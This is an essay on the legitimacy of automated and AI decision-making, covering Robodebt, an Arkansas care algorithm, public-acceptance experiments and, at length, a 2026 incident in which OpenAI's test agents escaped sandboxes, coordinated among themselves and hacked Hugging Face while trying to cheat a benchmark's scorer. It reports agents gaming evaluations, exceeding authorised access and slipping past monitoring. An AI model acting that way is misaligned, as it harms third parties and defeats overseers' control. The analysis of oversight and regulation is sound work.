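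Australia has been slow to reform automated decisions. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that another automated system had unlawfully cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments between 2022 and 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that the government still had no legal framework for such decisions, more than a year after consulting the public on one.

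### Whether an election is enough

Elected politicians were more closely involved in Robodebt than in the rules for aircraft, stock exchanges or power grids, and the scheme would have been legitimate if their approval were enough. The governing coalition had won the 2013 election with budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities. Ministers approved the scheme and put it in the 2015 budget. In a November 2016 press release quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, boasted that reviews had jumped from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

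Defenders of democratic authorship can answer that parliament is elected too, and that its Act required DHS to use actual fortnightly earnings. Ministers could not override the Act, so the scheme failed Beetham's condition of legality. The Cabinet committee also approved a proposal that concealed the use of averaging, and voters who supported debt recovery had not asked the government to claim money that people did not owe. This is a good answer, but it makes the test stricter, because the support of elected ministers is then insufficient without legal authority.

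The effect of amending the Act to permit averaging is harder to judge. Basing future benefits on annual income would have been an ordinary policy choice, but Robodebt reassessed past years, so the amendment would have had to be retrospective. The demand for A$5,525 from the woman in the example would then have been lawful but no fairer, because she had followed the rules that applied at the time.

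The Royal Commission expected that such an amendment would have met strong opposition, but people on benefits may not always be able to count on that. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) draws on the American legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued that courts should look harder at laws when the political process fails to protect minorities. Benefit recipients fit this theory imperfectly, since many citizens need support at some point, but they do have reason to fear speaking up. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten, a minister in the rival Labor government, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the government in office in 2017 used the media for a "counter-attack" that singled out recipients who had complained.

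Court cases ended DHS's use of averaging, which was still going on when the coalition won another election in May 2019. The next election did help, because Labor had promised a royal commission and set one up after winning in May 2022.

### Automation without expertise

The usual justification for American legislatures giving agencies broad powers is that governing a complex society takes expertise and flexibility that legislatures lack. Courts defer to agencies for similar reasons. Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies undermine this justification when they hand decisions to software that their staff do not understand and cannot adapt to individual cases. They point out that a legislature that wanted such decisions could hire the software company itself.

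Their leading example is Arkansas, which in 2016 began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how much home care disabled people needed. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine. State officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked and often lacked the expertise to detect its errors. A court ordered them to stop using it.

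Robodebt fits this argument only in part. Averaging is easy to understand, and the government had lawyers and compliance officers who knew what was wrong with it. Senior officials ignored that expertise, whereas Arkansas never had it. Both failures should weaken an agency's claim to deference by about as much, because a court has little reason to defer to knowledge that an agency does not use. The constitutional side of the argument is harder to apply to Australia, where ministers direct departments and DHS did not owe its authority to expertise alone. Calo and Citron also acknowledge that most of their examples come from American states, although their theory is about federal agencies.

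They want agencies to choose software that adds to the agencies' own expertise, not to give up software altogether. They also argue that American courts have tended to assume extra procedures are cheap in one case and expensive across thousands, whereas examining a program thoroughly is expensive only once and benefits everyone whose case it decides.

### Human administration at scale

Human officials also make many mistakes, so the failures of automated systems don't show that people would do better. In 2015 DHS ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff used the same tax data to claim a debt if nobody responded, and having people apply the rule did not make it lawful. In *Robodebt*, Moynihan warns against concluding that all automation is bad, and notes that automatic renewals can help Americans keep their public health insurance.

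Human mistakes are usually more varied than software errors. If 100 officers review 200 files each and one misunderstands the law, 200 files are at risk, while a mistaken rule in software affects all 20,000. But a software error is easier to correct, because changing the rule fixes every future case and the records should show whom the error affected. It would probably be harder to trace the people wronged by one confused officer.

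The comparison therefore depends heavily on how soon somebody corrects the rule. A month's delay would have exposed about 1,700 more people to a bad rule at the old pace of 20,000 reviews a year, and about 87,000 more at 20,000 a week.

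## AI agents and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

A lawyer could check the rule behind Robodebt, but AI agents decide their own steps as they go, so there is often no such rule to check. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone's authorisation.

### How agents differ from the earlier systems

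An AI agent is usually a language model running in a loop. A person gives it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run commands. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. The loop ends when the agent finishes the task or runs out of time or money.

The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS can order only a few manoeuvres, and engineers can test the whole lookup table of its successor. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps could follow 10²⁰ different sequences, far too many to test. A standing mandate for an agent therefore has to specify which systems the agent may use and when it must stop, because it can't list what the agent will do.

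Agents can also act on infrastructure that belongs to other people. Knight Capital's router did too, but Knight traded under the exchanges' rules, and the exchanges could cancel its trades. A website's owner usually has no agreement with the developer of an agent that visits the site.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, most of the activity came from a research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, was also involved.

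METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that some tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat and discovered they could exchange messages with agents in other sandboxes. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

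A chain of command formed among the agents without any person setting it up. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. When METR sampled 30 agents' records, it found that nine of the agents had at some point received work that traced back to this one. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary, reports that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours. In their logged reasoning, the agents assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, so they did not simply use it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around.

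Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out, according to a log quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong. Telling an agent its mandate may therefore do little unless something else enforces the limits.

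The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. It found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

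### Seven weeks of warnings

The agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. But OpenAI's own report shows that the company had signs of trouble long before the attack.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
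| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
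| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, plenty of time to stop a test. Its responders saw the activity and linked it to ExploitGym, but did not think it was serious enough to do so. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. In June, OpenAI detected the activity within the oversight window but made the wrong decision. In July, detection failed too, because OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it had ended.

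Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorting through its security data flagged the break-in, and that AI agents then analysed the attacker's log in hours instead of days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It used a freely downloadable model instead. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

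OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls it "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The evidence supports Bonta on the main point. In May, agents had already faced an impossible task, left each other messages, reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face credentials, though not all in the same run. OpenAI might not have predicted an attack by 700 agents, but it had good reason to expect another escape. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

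### Who took the risk and who chose it

OpenAI chose the test, ran it on its own machines and decided which safeguards to switch off. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval either, whereas the developers of ACAS X had to satisfy aviation authorities before an airliner could carry it.

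Developers have good reason to test models without filters, because they cannot design safeguards without knowing what a model can do, and may otherwise find out only after release. But OpenAI did not have to leave the agents largely unwatched when it switched off the filters. According to its report, the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

The risk fell on people who had no say in the test, including Hugging Face and its users, people whose login details the agents found online, and a customer of the cloud company Modal whose application the agents took over. OpenAI could have asked Hugging Face for permission to test agents against its systems, as companies sometimes do with human hackers, but it could not have asked everyone with a computer on the internet. Consent therefore fails here for much the same reason as it does with the payment filter,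 and a public authority is the obvious body to decide how much of this kind of risk is acceptable.

OpenAI has described the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". That appears to be true of the individual actions, but people at OpenAI gave the agents their tasks, removed the filters and restarted the tests on 7 July. If agents are tools, as Schneier argued in 2023, somebody has to answer for these decisions. OpenAI was entitled to test software on its own network, but not on Hugging Face's.

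Other organisations learned late, or only from OpenAI, that its agents had reached them. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California alleges that the targets included foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and IBTimes UK reports that the lawsuit also names Australian government websites. The Australian government was not notified of the incident involving its Medicare portal, part of the public health insurance system, until some time after the incident was discovered, and a parliamentary hearing followed. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot warn the people whose records may be at risk, so prompt notification matters even when an intruder takes nothing.

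### Investigations on the company's terms

Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement and hired forensic specialists. OpenAI investigated itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and invited METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and METR praises OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked. But reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 73 working days. The researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

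OpenAI decided which dates and questions the researchers would cover. Greenblatt explains that their work did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards were, how much damage was done, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. These were the main things an outsider would want to know before letting the tests resume. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

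METR acknowledges in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they are wrong. But an investigator who needs a company's goodwill to investigate the next incident is in a weaker position than Germany's BFU, which could criticise ICAO without needing an invitation to investigate.

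The California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. IBTimes UK reports that only 27 were public when the state sued. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

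Both accounts could be right, since a company can be open about its most famous incident and say little about the others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a way to close this gap. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. The LessWrong commenter goes further and would consider a law requiring companies to accept investigators with the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB.

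### Pausing and resuming

After the breach, OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown, saying it had paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It started its largest planned training run on 28 August.

Another research model got limited internet access on 20 September through a configuration error. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. Stock exchanges can pause trading in a single share much faster than this.

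OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It did not make this public until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest standard, because the agents in July had spent days on difficult routes.

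A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several new weaknesses found in a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI made each of these decisions itself. Its pauses were presumably expensive, and they came much sooner than any court order could have, since the lawsuit was filed about four months after the breach. But OpenAI was losing money during the pauses while also deciding when it was safe to resume. It had not published any conditions beforehand for when it had to stop or what it had to prove before starting again.

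### Which public powers are binding

On 2 August 2026, three weeks after the breach, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require its provider to reduce serious risks or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties on human oversight, in Article 14, do not yet apply.

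It is less clear whether they would have applied to this test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the model behind most of the attack was not, so the Act may not have covered a danger that arose during testing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has a similar gap. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack that exposes a company's private data might meet neither condition.

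The state's lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, therefore relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total up to $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but the requested order matters more than the penalties. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged practices.

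Bonta may also have authority under the agreement by which he and other officials cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. It required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes the agreement as binding. However, it binds only OpenAI, and the committee is part of the company it reviews.

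Most other American actions are inquiries. On 3 August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states also told the company to preserve its records, as The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, and an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. These inquiries can uncover evidence and lead to lawsuits or new laws, but a Senate inquiry cannot order a company to stop training a model.

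| Measure | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI transparency law | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI | Yes | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| California's lawsuit | Only if the court makes an order | Filed 16 November 2026 |
| White House accord | No | Signed 29 September 2026 |

President Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Even with the president's signature, the companies judge their own compliance, which is the main weakness Rost found in voluntary commitments.

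Outside auditors also need some authority of their own, and the 2025 versions of two California bills proposed ways to provide it. SB 813 would have had the state designate private expert bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency. Registration makes it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it doesn't give auditors the right to enter a company that refuses them.

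### The argument over pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

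The argument for coordination is that a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, while its rivals catch up and the danger from their models remains. This serious problem helps explain why OpenAI's pauses were short. But an agreement among competitors about how fast to improve their products would need public supervision even if their motives were good. Otherwise, the companies would be deciding for everyone else how much risk is worth taking, and Abiri's question about what entitles Meta to write the rules for public debate would apply to the whole industry.

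Others reject a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need one, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". They can argue that a slowdown would also delay the benefits, including better tools for defence. California has a lot to lose financially. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that industry-related venture investment in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, which helped to turn its budget deficit into a surplus.

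Hugging Face's experience supports part of this position. It could analyse the attack quickly because a capable model was freely available when the commercial ones refused. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, still defends open models and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). That is his personal estimate, and he runs a business built on open models. Even if he is right, a break-in can still be serious.

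Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued for making society resilient to AI by distributing it widely, comparing this to making cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison partly undercuts their argument, because legislatures passed the traffic laws, and nobody lets carmakers test prototypes at full speed on public roads just because cars have seat belts. In its complaint, California likewise argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments.

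The breach is weak evidence that the pace of development was to blame. OpenAI could have developed the same models just as quickly and still stopped the test in June, and a slower company with the same monitoring might have missed the same signs. Bonta replies that haste caused the poor monitoring. That is plausible, since OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, but a court would need evidence of why it restarted them.

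Evaluators inside the companies could help under either view, if they have enough access. OpenAI has started a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They will get access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo will look for signs that models are sabotaging their developer's work, but only in models and training periods agreed beforehand. OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

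This is far better than getting access six days after an incident. An evaluator present on 27 June might have questioned the advice to let the test continue, but could not have overruled it. If OpenAI had ignored the objection, public bodies might not have heard about it.

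## Experiments on public acceptance of machine decisions

The empirical version of the claim about legitimacy is that people trust the systems they think are legitimate. The most developed evidence for it predates modern AI and comes from research on police officers, judges and legislators.

### Fair procedure and favourable outcomes

In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* (2009), the psychologist Tom Tyler summarises his research on procedural justice, the fairness with which an authority makes decisions and treats people. For one study, he and Yuen Huo interviewed 1,656 residents of Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police and the courts. They asked how favourable and how fair the outcome was, how fair the procedure was, and how willing people were to accept the decision.

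Fair procedure was the best predictor of acceptance among both white and minority respondents. Tyler also distinguished willingly accepting a decision from merely complying with it. A fair procedure and a favourable outcome predicted compliance about equally well, but willing acceptance depended almost entirely on procedure.

Interviews like these cannot rule out that people call a procedure fair because they liked the result. Tyler had already tested this in 1994, in *Governing amid Diversity*, using vignettes, or short fictional scenarios. In each of two telephone experiments, 502 adults in the San Francisco Bay area heard about a committee of Congress. The committee in the first experiment considered federal aid to hospitals that allow abortions, and the one in the second considered job training for African Americans. Tyler varied whether the members represented all sides, whether the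 committee heard everyone's views or met behind closed doors, and what it recommended. He asked people whether they would vote for a candidate who supported the recommendation.

Balanced membership and open hearings both won votes, but agreement with the recommendation had a larger effect. Based on the figures in Tyler's tables, agreement accounts for about 15% of the variation in the abortion experiment, while the two features of the procedure together account for about 3%. In the job-training experiment, the shares are about 9% and 4%. People also rated the same procedure as fairer when they liked its result, so some of the apparent effect of procedure in the interviews may come from the outcome.

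Procedure mattered more when Tyler asked the second group about Congress in general. People who thought Congress was neutral felt more obliged to obey federal law, but those who thought its decisions favoured them did not feel significantly more obliged. Voting for a politician and obeying a law are different kinds of acceptance, and people can be expected to vote for what they want.

For automated systems, the more relevant alternative to legitimacy is performance. Sunshine and Tyler compared the two for the police in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*. Tyler reports that among 1,653 New Yorkers, the perceived legitimacy of the police better explained whether people obeyed the law and cooperated than did their views of how well the police fought crime. He acknowledges exceptions. In Ghana, effectiveness was the main source of political trust, and in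 a Slovene prison, inmates who saw the authorities as legitimate were no more likely to follow the rules.

Some researchers measure legitimacy by asking whether people feel obliged to obey an authority, but others ask whether people trust it or feel warmly towards it. If trust is part of the measure, the finding that people trust what they think is legitimate is partly true by definition.

### An EU budget set by machine

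Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, report an early experiment that applied these ideas to AI. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read a text of about 250 words on the European Union's annual budget of €160 billion. All of them saw the same chart of how the EU would spend the money, but the text gave one of three accounts of who decided:

- **Human (182 people):** the EU's political institutions set the budget, as they do now.
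- **Machine (204 people):** an AI system set it alone.
- **Hybrid (186 people):** an AI system proposed the budget and politicians passed it.

Participants then rated the arrangement on five-point scales. For input legitimacy, they rated whether people like them could influence the process and voice their opinions in it, and whether all citizens could take part. For throughput legitimacy, they rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was. Output legitimacy had two parts: whether the process would achieve stated goals such as protecting the environment, and whether participants accepted, agreed with and were satisfied with the decision.

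| Measure | Machine compared with human | Hybrid compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | 0.49 lower (*r* = 0.25) | 0.26 lower (*r* = 0.13) |
| Throughput legitimacy | 0.35 lower (*r* = 0.15) | No significant difference |
| Output: achieving goals | 0.22 lower (*r* = 0.11) | No significant difference |
| Output: accepting the decision | 0.35 lower (*r* = 0.15) | No significant difference |

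These effects are fairly small. The effect size *r* works like a correlation, so even the largest, 0.25, corresponds to about 6% of the variation in people's answers. The machine alone also scored lower than the hybrid on input legitimacy (*r* = 0.13) and acceptance (*r* = 0.15), but not significantly lower on achieving goals. It scored lower on throughput too, although the reported effect size of 0.19 is doubtful because the paper's table and text give the hybrid's score opposite signs.

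People were less willing to accept the same budget when a machine alone had chosen it. This supports the factual claim because it suggests that people care about who makes a decision as well as what the decision is. But participants also expected the machine to be worse at achieving the goals, so they may have been less willing to accept its decision because they thought it less reliable. Starke and Lünich had planned to ask whether the process was "reliable" and "trustworthy", which might have helped separate these explanations, but they dropped both items to make the statistical model fit better. They also counted acceptance as part of legitimacy, so the experiment cannot show that one leads to the other.

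The human arrangement also scored low on input legitimacy, averaging 1.90 out of 5, so the machine did worse than institutions that participants already thought gave them little say.

### Wind farms and a security threat

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), a newer study from the University of Düsseldorf, tested a decision about infrastructure. It came out in April 2026, but its 1,205 German respondents answered in July and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender and education.

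Respondents read one of two descriptions of how sites for wind turbines were chosen. In one, a citizens' council selected the sites, and in the other, an AI system proposed them using data that included local people's acceptance of wind power. A regional authority gave final approval in both. Some people in each group also read a statement by Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, that described energy as a weapon. The researchers thought a security threat might make people more willing to accept AI, because they would expect quick results from it, or less willing, because they would want somebody to hold responsible.

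The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy, a standardised effect of 0.12. The researchers detected no difference in throughput or output legitimacy. Habeck's statement did not significantly change any of these comparisons and, judging by the confidence intervals, probably shifted none of them by much more than a quarter of a point.

This is a weak test of urgency. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and even people who had not read the statement thought national security played some part in the decision. They rated its role at about 2.8 out of 5, compared with about 3.4 among those who had. The study also measured whether people noticed the security theme, not whether they felt any urgency.

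The study also did not isolate the effect of AI, as Lünich and colleagues acknowledge. German planners do not routinely use citizens' councils, so the human version gave the public an unusually visible role. The AI's disadvantage might have been smaller, or absent, if the study had compared it with ordinary officials.

Whether people favoured the decision depended far more on their attitude to wind power than on who chose the sites. In the full analysis, the standardised effects were 0.63 for attitude and 0.02 for the type of decision-making. As in Tyler's telephone experiments, people who wanted the result were more willing to accept it.

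### Speed, errors and the right of appeal

None of these experiments isolates the effect of speed. Researchers could do so by describing the same system, with the same error rate, to every participant, telling some that it decides in a tenth of a second and others that it takes a week, and separately varying whether a person reviews the decision. Without such a test, nobody can say whether people object to fast systems because of their speed or because no person is involved.

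The studies also do not compare an infrastructure task directly with a political choice. Together, they give little sign that people are more lenient about infrastructure, since adding AI reduced input legitimacy about as much in choosing wind-farm sites as in setting the EU budget. But choosing those sites is itself a slow political decision, so the finding is little evidence of how people would judge a relay that protects a power line.

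The evidence on reliability is mixed. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which people became less willing to delegate to an algorithm after it had made a poor choice, but also a study in which human mistakes reduced legitimacy more than algorithmic ones. They cite another study, on the American tax service, in which people considered AI more competent but human decisions more sincere and benevolent. Competence and good intentions may therefore affect trust separately, which fits the distinction between reliance and trust.

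In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 1,198 participants each considered tax, welfare and bail decisions, which were described in different ways. Some versions described human decision-making, others presented AI positively, and others dealt with dependence on AI or with people's ability to assess its decisions or their right to challenge them. Overall, 49% of answers favoured less AI in government and 19% favoured more. Participants tended to agree that "anonymous forces beyond my control" made decisions affecting their lives, with an average score of 5.07 out of 7. These figures combine all versions, including the human one, so they show general unease but not the effect of a right to challenge decisions.

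### Vignettes and lived dependence

Participants in a vignette experiment do not bear the consequences of their answers. They can reject an AI-made budget without being left with no budget, and accept a wind farm without living beside it. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which 50% of people accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% did if one stood within 500 metres of their homes. Tyler also warned that people find it hard to judge situations they have never experienced.

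General questions can mislead in the opposite direction. Only about 15% of Germans surveyed favoured using AI in political decisions when asked in general terms, yet the AI-supported wind-farm decision did about as well as the human one on most measures. People may be more pragmatic about a particular use with an official in charge than about the idea of AI in politics.

Stated acceptance also differs from behaviour. Tyler describes a study that checked the police records of Australians arrested for drunk driving. Over two years, police rearrested 3.3% of those who saw the law as more legitimate and 15.6% of those who saw it as less legitimate. This is a large difference in behaviour, but the researchers could not randomly assign people's views of the law. People who respect the law may differ in other ways, such as how much they drink.

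Behaviour that shows whether people accept an authority is harder to find where machines act alone. A driver can defy a police officer and a pilot can disobey a collision-avoidance order, so whether they accept the authority matters in practice. A household, however, cannot disobey the relay that cuts off its power. Its members can complain or vote for someone else, but if they do nothing, an observer cannot tell whether they approve of the system or have given up.

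The samples are narrow too. Tyler's main studies and the two AI experiments with published effects took place in the United States and Germany, and 59% of the participants who judged the EU budget had a university or similar education. Starke and Lünich cite a poll in which 43% of people in the Netherlands, but only 19% in Portugal, supported letting AI make policy decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a survey of 142 countries that found marked regional differences. The review also reports that 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. Studies that ask mainly educated people in rich countries could therefore overstate how widely people accept machine decisions.

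### How operators can manufacture legitimacy

Presentation alone can make people see a decision as more legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested an interactive display on policy topics with 181 people. The display showed personal experiences collected by an AI interviewer next to the predicted support for each policy. Using it increased trust and perceived legitimacy, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Learning why others disagree is a good reason to accept losing, so there is nothing dishonest about this effect. But a government could add the same display to a decision it had already made and did not intend to reconsider.

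Courtesy can have a similar effect. According to Tyler, people stopped by the police are less likely to think they were profiled if the officers treat them fairly. A police force that did choose people by race could therefore reduce suspicion by training its officers to be polite, without changing whom they stopped.

The easiest way for an operator of automated systems to gain public acceptance may be to add a human signature. In the EU experiment, approval by politicians returned the AI's ratings to the human level on every measure except input legitimacy. Participants could not know whether those politicians were able to judge the AI's proposals. Similarly, an insurer whose physicians sign denials in batches could truthfully say that a doctor approves each one. People may be right to want human control and still give credit to a supervisor who has very little of it.

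Belief in an authority can also make its abuses harder to notice. Tyler cites the psychologists Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton, who argued that people who accept an authority's right to decide may stop judging its orders for themselves. If so, a system the public strongly believes in could go unquestioned for longer.

Survey results therefore cannot prove that an operator has rightful authority, as Stone and Mittelstadt warn, nor does unpopularity disprove it. Tyler cites school desegregation in the American South in the 1950s as a case where the law conflicted with public views. Few people would now say that this conflict made the law's demands wrongful.

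Surveys can still help an operator find out whether people are likely to resist and what they object to. In both German experiments, people felt they had less say when officials approved the AI's proposals, and better results alone would not fix that. An operator who wants acceptance to count for more should make sure respondents know the system's error rate, who can change its rules and how to challenge a decision, and should let independent researchers ask the questions. A favourable answer would then be good evidence that people would be willing to authorise the system, but someone entitled to act for them would still have to authorise it.

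## Democratic control before and after the machine acts

Even if a survey showed that people would authorise a fast system, nobody could approve each of its actions on their behalf. Proposals for democratic control therefore call for people to decide before and after the system acts. An opinion piece in Digi.no, a Norwegian technology publication, argues that people should set mandates, limits and stopping rules in advance instead of approving outputs as the system produces them.

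### Six threats to legitimacy

Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describe six ways algorithms threaten a government's legitimacy and describe institutions that could reduce each threat. An earlier version for Dutch readers, *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur* (Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens, 2021), lists two threats each to input, throughput and output legitimacy.

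| Legitimacy | Threat | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Elected representatives lose control to developers and suppliers | Expert staff for parliament, political control over purchases, and software that reports how its rules have changed |
| Input | Citizens have no direct say | Public participation in design and monitoring |
| Throughput | Decisions breach privacy or other legal requirements | A legal test before use, a privacy assessment and an independent supervisor |
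| Throughput | Nobody can check the system or tell who is responsible | Open rules and data, and a clear division of responsibilities |
| Output | The system costs a lot and achieves little | Compulsory cost-benefit analysis and periodic audits |
| Output | The system is biased or leaves people without human contact | Critics on the design team, an impact assessment and a right to human reconsideration |

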